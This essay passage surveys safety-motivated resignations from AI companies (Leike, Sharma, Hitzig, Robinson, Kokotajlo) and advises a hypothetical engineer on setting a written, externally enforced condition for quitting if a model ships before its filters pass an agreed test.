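Jan Leike had a more specific complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, but the team reportedly never got it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar research.

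Leike used exit as a dissatisfied customer does, by moving to a competitor he preferred. That may reward the more careful company, and it let him keep doing the work he thought mattered. Coxon made the same move two years later and then concluded that changing companies wasn't enough.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with an open letter warning that the world was in peril from many connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to act according to one's values. He said he hoped to study poetry, and he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. A colleague might recognise the pressure he described, but the letter did not identify anything specific for managers to change.

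Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned from OpenAI that same month over a much narrower concern, one that readers could judge without first deciding whether AI might kill everyone. She left as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she feared a company holding records of people's most private thoughts would be tempted to use them to influence their behavior. She didn't object to all advertising, and she suggested other ways to pay for the service.

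David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, which no longer worked for such capable AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

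Officials can build on Robinson's proposal, and customers can watch for the problem Hitzig complained about. Coxon's warning reached far more people than either, but a reader who fully believed it might still not know what immediate steps to ask a company to take. The engineer could draw on all three by resigning over the one release, naming the test the filters hadn't passed if the company has made that public, and saying what would have persuaded her to stay.

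None of these departures clearly stopped a dangerous product. Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI may have done more to change a particular rule. He refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, which helped to expose agreements that OpenAI then abandoned. But he could point to a clear injustice, which most people who leave over the pace of AI development can't do.

### Setting conditions for leaving

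An employee who decides to stay should write down what would make her leave. 80,000 Hours advises staff to be ready to quit, and to keep savings and friendships outside the company so that they can. That preparation is useful only if she recognises when it is time to leave, and she may not after two more years among people who find each new risk normal.

The engineer could write, "If the company releases this model before its filters pass the agreed test, I will resign within 30 days." She could add a milder condition that obliges her to reconsider, such as the company refusing twice more to set a date for the test. She should also choose a day, say 1 March, to compare what has happened with what she wrote, even if no crisis prompts her to.

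She should give a copy to someone outside the company who owns no shares in it and isn't afraid to annoy her. A former teacher or an old friend would do. Her husband is a less suitable choice because he would also lose money if she left. Whoever she chooses should put 1 March in their own diary and ask her that day whether her condition for leaving has been met.

She can't tell him company secrets, so she should describe the condition using public facts or show him only its general form. On the day, he can ask whether the condition was met, and she can answer yes or no. If even that answer would reveal something confidential, she should have a lawyer hold the document instead.

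Some evidence from a very different setting suggests that outside enforcement helps people keep difficult promises. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, reports a trial that offered Filipino smokers a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference. Only about one in nine accepted the offer, which suggests that many people avoid commitments that would be enforced.

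The engineer could make a similar arrangement with her shares, promising that if the condition is met and she stays beyond the 30 days, any shares that vest afterwards will go to a charity her friend has chosen. Otherwise, the prospect of about $83,000 in shares each month would give her a strong reason to convince herself that she needs more time.

People tend to loosen even careful conditions. If the company gives the model only to a hundred selected customers, she may decide this isn't a release. If it offers her a promotion, she can tell herself that she will soon have enough influence to fix the problem. If two worried colleagues resign, she may feel that she is the only one left who can object, as Hirschman would have predicted. If the company replaces the agreed test with an easier one, much as Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause, she may quietly adopt the new test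 as her own.

Some changes to her condition are reasonable. For example, a release to a hundred hospitals, with specialists watching every request, might be much safer than the one she had in mind. She should be able to revise the condition, but only before the date, in writing, and because of evidence about the danger. Her friend should also agree that he would have accepted her reason on the day she first showed him the document. If she needs a second extension, he should ask her what she would now advise a colleague who had made the same promise.

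She should apply the condition just as strictly when it means staying. If the filters pass the test in February, she can stay without breaking her word, even if she still feels uneasy. Her unease may mean she has noticed a different danger, in which case she should write a new condition for the next model and give her friend another date.
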